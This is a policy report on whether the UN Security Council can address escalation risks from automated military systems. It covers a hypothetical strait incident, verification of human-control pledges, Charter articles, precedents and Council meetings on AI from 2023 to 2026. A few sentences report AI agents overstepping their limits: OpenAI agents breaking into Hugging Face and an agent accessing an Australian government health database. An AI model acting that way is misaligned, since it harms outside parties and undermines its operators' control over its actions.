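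The words "decision to use" do not cover the software that reports an attack. A leader who wrongly believes that 200 missiles are on their way can still make a fully human decision to launch. Even the Soviet Perimeter system could arguably have met the pledge, because an officer in a bunker made the final choice. The American policy of 2022 was broader, covering all actions critical to a president's decision. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems, which would address the cause of most of the false alarms described earlier.

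In late 2025, the General Assembly addressed the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications in a resolution. Several nuclear-armed states voted against it. The resolution would not have bound them even if they had supported it, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments both published commitments to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables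 and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The texts do not define an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. A stray shot from a ship's gun might not count as one, because radar-guided guns worked automatically long before modern AI. The planned military memorandum may therefore matter more for the strait. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability last.

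The channel would also depend on how quickly each government learned what had happened, and OpenAI took 11 days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The pledge to involve humans in military AI decisions comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day, covered in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

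Bessent described the pledge in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could rule out an automatic gun. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A gun shooting down a drone is not a major operation, so under the second version the whole exchange in the strait could take place without breaking the pledge. Even the first version might permit it if the captain's decision to switch on automatic mode counts as involvement.

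Definitions could also weaken a written pledge. China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count only systems that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated". A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that ban, even if nobody had time to use the switch.

### How anyone could check

A promise to keep a person in the loop is hard to verify because it concerns software that outsiders cannot inspect. During the Cold War, states could count missile silos by satellite, but a destroyer looks the same from above whether its gun is in automatic or manual mode, and the crew can change the mode in a second. Even an inspector who examined the software could not be sure that the ship was still running it the next day. Navies also have good reason to keep the code secret, because a rival who read it could learn how to deceive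 the system.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) discusses several ways to deal with the difficulty of verifying limits on military AI, including more intrusive inspections and restrictions on computing hardware. It also suggests regulating weapons' physical features and observable behaviour. Physical limits are the easiest to check. If both navies had agreed to keep missiles off uncrewed boats, the boat in the strait could not have returned fire, whatever software it ran. But the navies would give up a weapon they may want in a war.

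A ship's response times give partial evidence of whether a person is deciding when to fire. If it regularly returns fire within two seconds, nobody is making an informed decision about each shot. A slow reply proves much less, because software can wait too. But a delay slows an exchange whether or not a person is thinking during it, so rivals could promise a minimum delay before firing at crewed ships, which each side could time from outside. Even after 30 encounters without a violation, an observer could be 95% confident only that the other side breaks the promise less than about one time in ten. The crew might also use different settings in a crisis.

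In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check after an attack whether a person had approved it. Each weapon would record what the operator saw and did, then compute a hash of the record, a short code that would be different if the record were changed. The state would keep the record secret but immediately deposit the hash with an international body. In a dispute, the state could release the record, and inspectors could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the record since the deposit. They could not tell from the hash whether the record was genuine to begin with, or whether the operator had thought before approving the attack.

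Formal checks of this kind need an agreement, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But A could keep sealed records without a treaty and offer them over a hotline after an incident. In the earlier example, B put the chance that A was hostile at 47% after A's gun shot down the drone. Suppose a peaceful A would call to explain the mistake 90% of the time, and a hostile A would do the same 50% of the time to gain time. The call would lower B's estimate to about 33%. If the call came with records that a hostile A could fake only 10% of the time, the estimate would instead fall to about 9%.

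## Whether such risks fall within the Security Council's powers

If A released its sealed records and B did not believe them, either government could take the dispute to the Security Council. A third country whose merchant ships use the strait could too, because Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member state do so. Few lawyers would doubt that the Council may deal with the matter once someone has fired. States disagree about whether the danger of fast automated weapons is enough in itself to let the Council act before then.

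### What the Charter allows

| Article | What the Council may do | What it must establish first |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Take up questions of international peace and security on behalf of all members | A connection with peace and security |
| 26 | Draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to member states | Nothing more, but states may reject the plans |
| 34 | Investigate a dispute, or a situation that might lead to friction between states | That there is such a dispute or situation |
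| 39 | Make recommendations, or decide on measures under Articles 41 and 42 | That peace is threatened or already broken, or that a state has committed aggression |
| 41 | Order measures without armed force, such as sanctions | A finding under Article 39 |
| 42 | Use or authorise force | The same finding, and that Article 41 measures have failed or would be inadequate |

Article 24 gives the Council broad responsibility for peace but little detail on how to carry it out. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that the article gives the Council general powers beyond the specific ones listed in later chapters. The Council can therefore hold a debate or issue a statement without citing any other article. But its responsibility for peace is only "primary", so the General Assembly can work on the same subject.

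The text of Article 26 fits a general danger best, because it concerns weapons rather than disputes. An armed uncrewed boat is plainly an armament, but it is less clear that targeting software such as Maven is one. The Council has never sent member states the plan for regulating armaments that the article calls for, and the Military Staff Committee, which is supposed to help draft it, has done little since the late 1940s. Article 11 also lets the General Assembly consider the principles of disarmament, and states have negotiated most arms treaties outside the Council.

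The threshold in Article 34 is low, since almost any shooting between two navies "might lead to international friction". An investigation is only meant to find out whether the dispute or situation is likely to endanger peace if it continues. The Council can then recommend ways to settle it. The Council doesn't have to send its own investigators, and a United Nations survey of its practice also covers fact-finding by other bodies.

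The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace" under Article 39. Security Council Report describes the Council's findings of such threats as political rather than strictly legal, and notes that some have concerned events that involved no armed force. The Council also doesn't have to decide whether anyone intended the threat or who was to blame, so it could find that a malfunction threatens the peace even if nobody meant to escalate.

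Under Article 40, the Council can call on both sides to take provisional measures before it decides on sanctions or force, without ruling on which of them is right. It relied on Articles 39 and 40 in 1987 when it demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. In the strait, it could call on A and B to take their guns and boats out of automatic mode near each other while investigators compared the two sets of records. This might prevent a second exchange, though it would come far too late to affect the first.

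There are few legal checks on how the Council uses these powers. In 1992 it banned flights to and from Libya, which had refused to hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The International Court of Justice refused Libya's request for interim protection because UN members have to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, but no court routinely checks whether it has done so, and in most cases the effective limit on the Council is how its members vote.

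The Lockerbie case also shows how an incident can lead the Council to find a threat to the peace. The Council made that finding more than three years after the bombing, based on Libya's failure to cooperate and to show that it had renounced terrorism. If A's gun sank a ship by mistake, the Council would probably find it easier to call A's refusal to switch the gun off a threat than to call the sinking one.

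### Whether the technology matters

None of these articles mentions a particular weapon. In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the General Assembly an opinion on whether a state could ever lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons, which the public did not know about when states signed the Charter in June 1945. The Court said that the Charter's rules on force apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". By the same reasoning, A could not escape those rules by arguing that software had fired the weapon.

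States have accepted this in newer fields. According to Security Council Report, UN expert and working groups have repeatedly agreed by consensus that the Charter applies to what states do in cyberspace. The General Assembly took the same position on military AI in a December 2024 resolution.

The UN Charter's old wording can cover some new measures. Article 41 lists the interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and some lawyers read the last phrase as covering the internet. The list only gives examples in any case, so the Council could probably order a state to disconnect a server or keep its uncrewed boats in port. Article 42 is harder to apply to new measures because it refers to action by "air, sea, or land forces". Some lawyers argue that its purpose also allows the Council to authorise a forcible cyber operation, but this reading has less support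 in the text.

The Court's statement concerns the use of force, so it establishes that an automated attack is still an attack, but it leaves open whether a weapon that nobody has used can be a threat to the peace. In its next sentence, the Court added that the Charter neither expressly prohibits nor permits any specific weapon. If effects matter and technology does not, the presence of AI cannot by itself bring a subject within the Council's powers or take one out. Anyone arguing that a subject falls within those powers must still show how the technology affects relations between states.

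### When there has been an incident

In the strait, A has destroyed B's drone, B's boat has fired a missile, and the two governments disagree about who started it. Article 34 clearly allows the Council to investigate both the disagreement and the shooting. Investigators would want to know whether the gun was in automatic mode, but the Council could investigate either way.

The Council has handled similar cases without debating whether it had the power to do so. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, a draft resolution deplored the attack and invited the Secretary-General to investigate. Nine members voted for it and four abstained, but Poland voted against it and the Soviet Union vetoed it. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, investigated anyway, but the Soviet Union withheld the flight recorders, and ICAO could not complete its inquiry until 1993, after Russia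 had released them.

After the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, Iran asked for an urgent meeting of the Security Council, and on 20 July 1988 all fifteen members, including the United States, voted for resolution 616. The Council expressed deep distress at the downing and welcomed ICAO's decision to investigate, but it did not condemn the United States or find a threat to the peace. The ship's Aegis combat system had been central to the incident, but the Council did not need to take a position on automation to consider it.

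In both cases, a permanent member voted on a matter in which its own forces had done the shooting. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on peaceful settlement, including decisions to investigate under Article 34. The rule could stop a permanent member from vetoing an investigation of its own automated weapon, but the Council has rarely applied it. A government can also try to avoid the rule by denying that there is a "dispute" in the Charter's sense.

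The drones that entered Poland in September 2025 are an even closer parallel to the lost drone in the strait. The Council met at Poland's request on 12 September, two days after the incursion. Poland regarded the incursion as deliberate. Russia said that it had not planned to hit targets in Poland and disputed that its drones had the range to get there, while Belarus said that some drones had gone astray because of jamming. The Council did not have to establish whether the incursion was deliberate, inadvertent or accidental before meeting, and it adopted no text. An early public meeting also puts each government's explanation on record, though this can make the explanation harder to change when better evidence arrives.

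Cyber incidents fit the same articles but are harder to handle. In the earlier example, A's software disabled a hijacked computer in neutral country C and closed C's main port. A would complain of an intrusion and C of an attack. Security Council Report suggests that Article 34 could cover disagreements about who carried out a cyber operation, how the law classifies it and what effects it had. Australia, Estonia and Japan have said that the Council can use its powers over disputes and threats in cyber cases. Even Brazil, which is wary of Council debates on the subject, accepts that the Council may need to respond to specific cyber incidents with "tangible impacts" on peace and security, and the closure of C's port would meet that description.

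Russia objects that until attribution becomes more reliable, such meetings may turn into exchanges of unproven accusations. This is a good reason to be slow to name a culprit, but a weak reason not to investigate, because the Council's power to investigate under Article 34 is most useful when the facts are in doubt. The Council has blamed the wrong party before. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The same day, at Spain's urging, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1530, which condemned the attack and blamed it on the Basque separatist group ETA. Islamist militants had carried it out. The resolution led to no military action against ETA, but wrongly blaming a state for an attack by software could be far more dangerous.

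### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose A and B have both given armed systems permission to fire, but neither has fired. If their fleets operate close together, the Council could still treat this as a "situation" under Article 34. It did something similar in October 1962, when it met over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The missiles were unused and the American naval quarantine had not yet begun. The Council adopted no resolution, but it had identifiable weapons, governments and places to discuss.

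The article is much harder to apply to a worldwide danger. If dozens of armed forces are automating their defences, there is no single dispute to investigate and no pair of governments to call on. Some of the relevant decisions, such as how a company tests its software, also look like domestic matters, in which Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening. That bar does not apply to enforcement measures, which the Council could take if it found a threat to the peace under Article 39.

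The Council has made such findings about general dangers. At its first summit, on 31 January 1992, its members declared the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security. The declaration was a presidential statement and did not order any state to do anything. It is the closest precedent for a statement on automated weapons because it concerned whole classes of weapons rather than one country's arsenal.

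The Council turned the same idea into law in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, which contains Articles 39 to 42, it required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. The resolution also covers their means of delivery, including "unmanned systems" specially designed for the purpose. It therefore already applies to a drone built to spread nerve gas, whether a pilot or software steers the drone.

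According to Security Council Report, Morocco suggested in September 2025 that the Council consider a similar approach to AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. This would not cover the strait case, since A's gun and B's boat belong to states. Resolution 1540 required relatively little of the permanent members because it did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals, but a resolution on how rival navies' weapons react to each other would apply directly to their forces, and they could veto it.

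The Security Council's response to Ebola is another kind of precedent. In September 2014, when the disease had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, resolution 2177 described the extent of the outbreak as a threat to international peace and security. ESIL's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* notes that the Council ordered no measures under Articles 41 or 42, but considers the Council's role crucial in coordinating the international response, attracting money and building momentum. A similar finding about automated weapons could also have some effect without sanctions, for example by prompting governments to tell each other which of their systems can fire automatically.

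The Council was more hesitant about COVID-19. Resolution 2532, adopted in July 2020, described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" international peace and security. This wording comes from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, which contains Article 34, and is weaker than a finding of a threat. ESIL calls the resolution a step behind the one on Ebola. COVID-19 had by then killed far more people than Ebola, so the death toll alone did not determine the wording. The lower standard might suit military AI better, because it concerns what may happen if a situation continues.

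In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution on climate change and security. It would mainly have asked the Secretary-General to report on climate-related risks and build them into the UN's conflict-prevention work. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, India also voted against and China abstained. The draft was far less demanding than resolution 1540, so harsh measures do not explain its failure. Russia and India objected to the Council taking on climate change as a general subject, but a veto does not prove that the Council lacks the legal power to do so. The twelve members who voted in favour evidently thought it had that power.

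These precedents support the view that a threat to the peace need not be a particular incident. They give weaker support to a finding about automated escalation, because each followed actual events. Ebola was already killing people in 2014, the 1992 statement came after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and resolution 1540 came soon after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted passing on nuclear technology. There has been no comparable case of machine-speed escalation between states so far.

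Supporters of early action reply that if the Council waits for such a case, it will act too late. Security Council Report argues that the dangers of new technologies may become clear only after armed forces have deployed them widely, when they are harder to contain. This is a good argument for using powers that require little proof, such as holding debates under Article 24 and opening investigations under Article 34. It is a weaker argument for coercive measures, because the Council would have to decide which states to restrain from doing what before anyone had shown which systems were dangerous.

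### Russia's doubt about the subject

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Council in September 2025 that he could not see how the general topic of AI fit its mandate. According to a UN transcript of the debate, he thought AI-assisted cyberattacks belonged in the General Assembly's new permanent forum on digital security, and military AI in specialised bodies such as the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission. He considered it premature to move the discussion to the Council because these bodies had not yet agreed on basic terms. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) had already noted Russia's concern that the Council might pre-empt the results of such talks.

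Polyanskiy had a point about the breadth of the topic, since speakers that day also discussed jobs, electricity use and the training of developing countries' workforces, most of which have only a distant connection with war. But his objection is much weaker when applied to how rival states' automated weapons might react to each other. He himself warned that a race to develop AI could, like the arms race, threaten humanity's future. A danger of that kind seems to fall at least partly within the Council's mandate to maintain peace.

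The argument for specialised forums is stronger when the task is to write rules. The Geneva group has the experts, and many more states can take part than in the Council. But the group covers only lethal autonomous weapons, not warning systems or software that advises commanders. The Council also would not need an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon to ask why a particular gun had fired.

Other members see a clear connection with the Council's mandate. In the same debate, Slovenia argued that AI's effects on peace by their nature require the Council to act. China called the Council's role in AI governance indispensable, and France saw a specific role for it alongside other UN work. Britain named miscalculation and unintended escalation among the dangers. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that in his country's recent fighting with India, one nuclear-armed state had used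 autonomous loitering munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles against another for the first time. He argued that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy. Pakistan was a party to that conflict, so his account was not neutral, but it linked the subject to a real confrontation between states.

### Brazil's warning

In July 2023, Brazil's ambassador warned the Security Council "not to overly securitize the topic" of AI by concentrating discussion there, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. He said that developers had created AI mostly for civilian purposes, and that its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. He considered the General Assembly the best place for a structured, long-term discussion.

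Security rules could, in practice, restrict civilian technology. A resolution modelled on 1540 might lead governments to control exports of chips or software that hospitals need as much as armies do. China supports a Council role but opposes stretching the concept of national security, which it sees as an excuse for technological barriers. The risk to civilian technology would be small with a rule about when a ship's gun may fire by itself, but could be large with a rule about advanced AI models in general.

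In the same speech, Brazil's ambassador said that the Council should remain vigilant and ready to respond to any incidents involving AI. Brazil thus accepts the Council's competence over a shooting in the strait but doubts that the Council should lead on AI as a whole. This division is sensible, provided that the Council does some preparation in advance. If its members learned how automatic modes work only after a ship had sunk, they would struggle to judge the two sides' accounts.

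### Fifteen states making rules for 193

States including India and Pakistan complained in 2004 that the Council was acting as a world legislature with Resolution 1540, although Pakistan, then a Council member, eventually voted for it. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, whereas a resolution of this kind binds every UN member, even though most had no vote on it. Egypt raised the same objection in 2024 about cyber threats, arguing that the Council should not legislate on matters that require an inclusive process. Ghana had told the Council in 2023 that it should not devise principles for AI by itself, because all UN members have an equal stake in the technology.

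All UN members agreed in Article 24 of the UN Charter that the Council acts on their behalf, and in Article 25 to carry out its decisions. But they gave it this authority so that it could act promptly to keep the peace, which justifies an emergency order better than permanent rules on how armed forces design their software. The Council's composition further weakens the case for such rules. Russia's representative, Polyanskiy, complained that Western states are over-represented and could write rules that protect their technological lead. Russia could veto such rules, but most developing countries have no veto.

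A few governments would give the Council a larger role in making rules. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, suggested in 2025 that it could take the lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people. Most supporters of a Council role are more cautious. Switzerland said in 2023 that the Council should monitor the threat AI may pose to peace while following the Assembly's lead on the legal framework. Malta spoke of an "anticipatory role". Ghana proposed that states voluntarily notify each other about their AI-enabled military systems to prevent unintended conflicts. The Council could encourage such notices without legislating.

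The United States has a different objection. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This position would rule out general regulation by the Assembly as much as by the Council, but it would not stop the United States from supporting an investigation of a shootdown.

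Small arms offer a model for dividing the work between the General Assembly and the Security Council. In 2001 a UN conference called by the Assembly agreed on a programme against the illicit trade in them. The Council has dealt with them mainly in particular conflicts, through arms embargoes, expert panels that trace violations, and peacekeeping missions that help collect weapons. The research organisation Security Council Report thinks the Council could approach cyber threats similarly. For automated weapons, the Assembly or a treaty conference might agree on rules for encounters at sea, and the Council could then demand that two particular navies follow them during a crisis. So far there are no such rules for the Council to apply.

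### What a threat finding would need

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that AI's implications for deciding what counts as a threat under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The center attributes part of the difficulty to the Council's design, which was meant for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI can obscure who acted and why. It wants the Council to clarify how AI-related dangers bear on findings under Article 39.

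Council members have been careful not to commit themselves on this question. In a joint statement on 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to keep watching what AI means for it. The Stimson Center observes that the statement takes no position on AI governance, reflecting disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any part in it.

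Existing precedents suggest that a convincing case might identify the states and weapons involved and show that each side's systems could detect and respond to the other's without human approval. There would probably have been at least one near miss, after which one or both governments had refused to restore human control or to agree on a way to stop firing. On those facts, the Council could reasonably find a threat to the peace before anyone had died. But most of the evidence would be in the two navies' secret software and records, so the Council might have to begin with an investigation under Article 34, and both navies would be reluctant to disclose this material.

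## What the Security Council has done about AI, 2023 to 2026

Security Council members have so far done little more on AI than hold meetings and agree on one general statement about science. Demanding two navies' secret records would be a much more forceful use of the Council's powers. Security Council Report lists 23 Council meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, of which 14 were informal and five were about AI. The table covers those five, the meeting that produced the statement, and the main steps since.

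| Date | Convener | Form | Subject | Agreed Council text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Opportunities and risks of AI | None |
| 19 December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting | AI, hate speech and disinformation | None, as the format allows none |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Briefing | Scientific developments | Presidential statement |
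| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | AI | None |
| 4 April 2025 | Greece, with France and South Korea | Arria-formula meeting | Safe and trustworthy AI | None, as the format allows none |
| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | AI | None |
| 31 December 2025 | Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia | Joint statement | AI | None, as the text speaks only for the four |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Safety risks of advanced AI | None reported |
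| 18 November 2026 | Some Council members | Informal expert group | Technology, peace and security | None, as the group does not negotiate texts |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia, as president | Open debate | Conflict resolution and new technology | None reported |

The Security Council has no separate agenda item for AI and receives no regular report on it, so the subject comes up when a government that cares about it holds the presidency, which rotates monthly. Seventeen months passed between the first and second formal meetings on AI.

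### The first meetings, in 2023

Britain called the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI during its presidency in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. The briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guterres called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons deeply alarming. Clark said governments should not leave AI development to companies alone. Zeng wanted people to keep control of all AI-enabled weapons and suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI and peace. Cleverly said AI challenged basic assumptions about defence and deterrence.

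The meeting produced no text. Some governments proposed a new UN body for AI, and Guterres welcomed the idea, but the General Assembly took it up instead of the Council. In August 2025, the Assembly settled the terms of a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Guterres has since pointed the Council to both. Neither has a military remit, so they do little to reduce the risk of unintended escalation in the strait.

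The informal meeting that December dealt with AI's effect on hate speech and false information. These can make a crisis worse, for example if a faked video shows sailors dying in an attack that never took place. But they do so through public opinion, over hours or days, whereas the destroyer's gun acts within seconds.

### The statement of October 2024

Switzerland's meeting of 21 October 2024 had a broad subject, "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security". According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), two neuroscientists from Lausanne, Jocelyne Bloch and Grégoire Courtine, described implants that let paralysed people walk again by decoding their thoughts. Courtine added that their patients can also steer a drone by thought alone, and that he expected others to want this for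 military use.

On the same day, the Council adopted a presidential statement drafted by Switzerland. In it, the Council affirmed that scientific developments must be consistent with international law, including the UN Charter. It said that scientific fields are converging and may speed up advances in technology, with promise and risks for international peace. It also called for cooperation and help for countries with less access to science.

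The Council's most important commitment here is to "take into account scientific advances more systematically". According to Security Council Report's summary, the Council will do this only where appropriate, in line with its mandate, and as far as the advances affect peace and security. The statement presents this as a continuing commitment, which implies that members were already doing it. It sets no tasks or deadlines, so a member could cite it when asking for a meeting but could not point to anything the others had failed to deliver.

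Earlier drafts went further. According to Security Council Report, three elements disappeared during the negotiations.

The first was a clause encouraging the Secretary-General, where appropriate, to cover scientific advances in reports on situations already on the Council's agenda. If the strait had been on that agenda, such a report could have listed the ships known to run their defences in automatic mode. The proposal was modest because it would not have covered a strait that was not yet on the agenda. But it would have produced information regularly, without depending on a sympathetic president.

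The drafts also mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists who could supply the Council with evidence. The Council's diplomats seldom know how a ship's gun classifies a radar track. Without their own advisers, they depend on whoever that month's president invites, or on the two governments in the dispute.

The third cut removed the need to anticipate the effects of science, which the drafts had included alongside the need to take them into account. The title of the meeting had begun with the word the Council dropped, and Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, had explained its purpose as preparing, "in a word, to anticipate". This is the most serious of the three cuts for machine-speed escalation, because if an exchange of fire can run through 30 rounds in a minute, the Council can influence it only beforehand.

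The statement still has some value because any of the fifteen members could have blocked it. Its adoption shows that Russia, China and the United States all accepted that scientific change deserves more systematic attention from the Council. Members have not agreed on even a statement about cyber threats. After a debate in June 2021, Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity and consulted the other members. It dropped the draft because members disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with talks in the General Assembly. Switzerland may have succeeded because its subject was broader and its text asked for less.

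Several members soon asked for what the negotiators had removed. At the meeting, Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, proposed regular "horizon-scanning" talks on new technology and briefings by UN experts. Mozambique asked for regular briefings and reports on scientific advances. When the members met again in December, Slovenia asked for AI to be included in the Council's briefings, and in September 2025 it asked for regular updates from the Secretary-General. Somalia called for monitoring and early warning.

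### From Washington's meeting to Seoul's

The United States called the next formal meeting, on 19 December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. The official record, also titled *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), contains briefings by Guterres and the AI scientists Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University.

LeCun argued for free, open models that any country could adapt. He saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and said it could not really reason or plan. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence, probably in a decade or two, but to remain under human control. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents divided up the work of breaking into Hugging Face. His description of AI's limits had dated quickly, which is one reason a briefing every year or so is a poor way for the Council to keep up.

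Li asked governments to invest in public research and proposed an international AI institute. She mentioned "the misuse of autonomous systems" once, in a list of risks that researchers did not yet understand well. Neither scientist discussed how armed forces might react to each other's machines.

In April 2025 Greece, with France and South Korea, held an informal meeting on safe and trustworthy AI, co-sponsored by Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands. Elected members often use informal meetings for new subjects because they don't need everyone's agreement to hold one.

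South Korea then organised the first open debate on AI, in which any UN member could ask to speak. President Lee Jae-myung chaired the first sitting on 24 September 2025, and so many governments wanted to speak that the debate ran into a third day. Guterres, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yejin Choi of Stanford gave briefings at the first sitting, according to a UN transcript.

Guterres put human control over the use of force first among his four priorities. He also asked for more transparency and confidence-building, especially in conflict zones. Bengio warned that nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably follow instructions, and that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He said countries that distrust each other would need technical means to verify any agreement, as they had for nuclear weapons. Choi spoke mainly about building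 smaller models that more countries could afford and that would work in more languages.

In its concept note, South Korea had asked governments about the most immediate risks from the "misuse" of AI and what the Council could do about them. That word fits what terrorists and hackers might do, but it describes the strait poorly, because both navies there use their weapons as intended and still end up in a fight.

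The debate ended without a text. Three months later, on the last day of Slovenia's term on the Council, four members issued a joint statement, which only they had to approve. It says that misuse of AI may worsen existing conflicts and create new threats. It also returns to the idea of anticipation, urging Council members and others to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks".

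### Company heads before the Council

Government leaders and ministers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches at the 2026 General Assembly, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council discussed terrorists' use of AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that day that members were set to adopt a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about naming specific groups and about new wording on technology. Permanent members usually find it easier to agree about armed groups than about their own forces. If wording on technology was hard to agree on even in a statement about terrorism, a text on the destroyer's gun would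 be much harder to agree on.

France convened the Council's most prominent AI meeting so far on 23 September. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. The Council heard from Bengio, by then a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and from three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Two months earlier, OpenAI had accidentally attacked Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation calls the meeting the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

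On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. This was a real but milder version of a case discussed earlier, in which an American company's software breaks into another state's computers. It was milder because Australia is a US ally and the database did not hold missile warnings.

France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to get, and that this brings AI within the Council's mandate. The argument builds on the Council's earlier work on the spread of weapons to people who should not have them. It does not depend on how rival armed forces might interact, so it does not address the strait.

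Several of the speakers' proposals would help there, though. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. The American and Chinese governments set up their own incident channel that month without publishing a definition. Altman wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of essential services and technical experts to share warnings. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways to evaluate advanced models. Stanciuc reports that Bengio went further and asked governments to license the most advanced AI.

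These reporting systems would mostly help with cyber incidents and companies' AI agents. A navy would be unlikely to report an incident involving its own gun while the other side's boat was still in range. A shared definition of an incident could still help after the shooting, because both governments would know whether they had promised to discuss it.

The permanent members did not reach a common position. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, summarises their statements. Barrot wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global system of AI governance. Britain's foreign secretary stressed the transparency of AI companies and better protection against accidents. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for unity and equal weight for development and security. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no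 reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation quotes a speech in which he also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control what AI does, but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to proceed by consensus. On that view, each state decides whether its captains may leave a gun in automatic mode, even though another state's navy bears the consequences.

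The United States changed its position less than two years after convening the Council's AI meeting, and a new administration had taken office in between. A country's position on whether the Council should deal with AI therefore depends partly on who governs it, and an initiative that fails one year might pass in another.

### An expert group and another debate

Security Council Report recommended in March 2026 an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Britain started a group of this kind on protecting civilians in 2009, and Germany and others started one on climate in 2020. The group on protecting civilians meets mainly before the Council renews the mandate of a peace operation. UN officials brief the diplomats, who discuss what the Council could do but do not negotiate a text.

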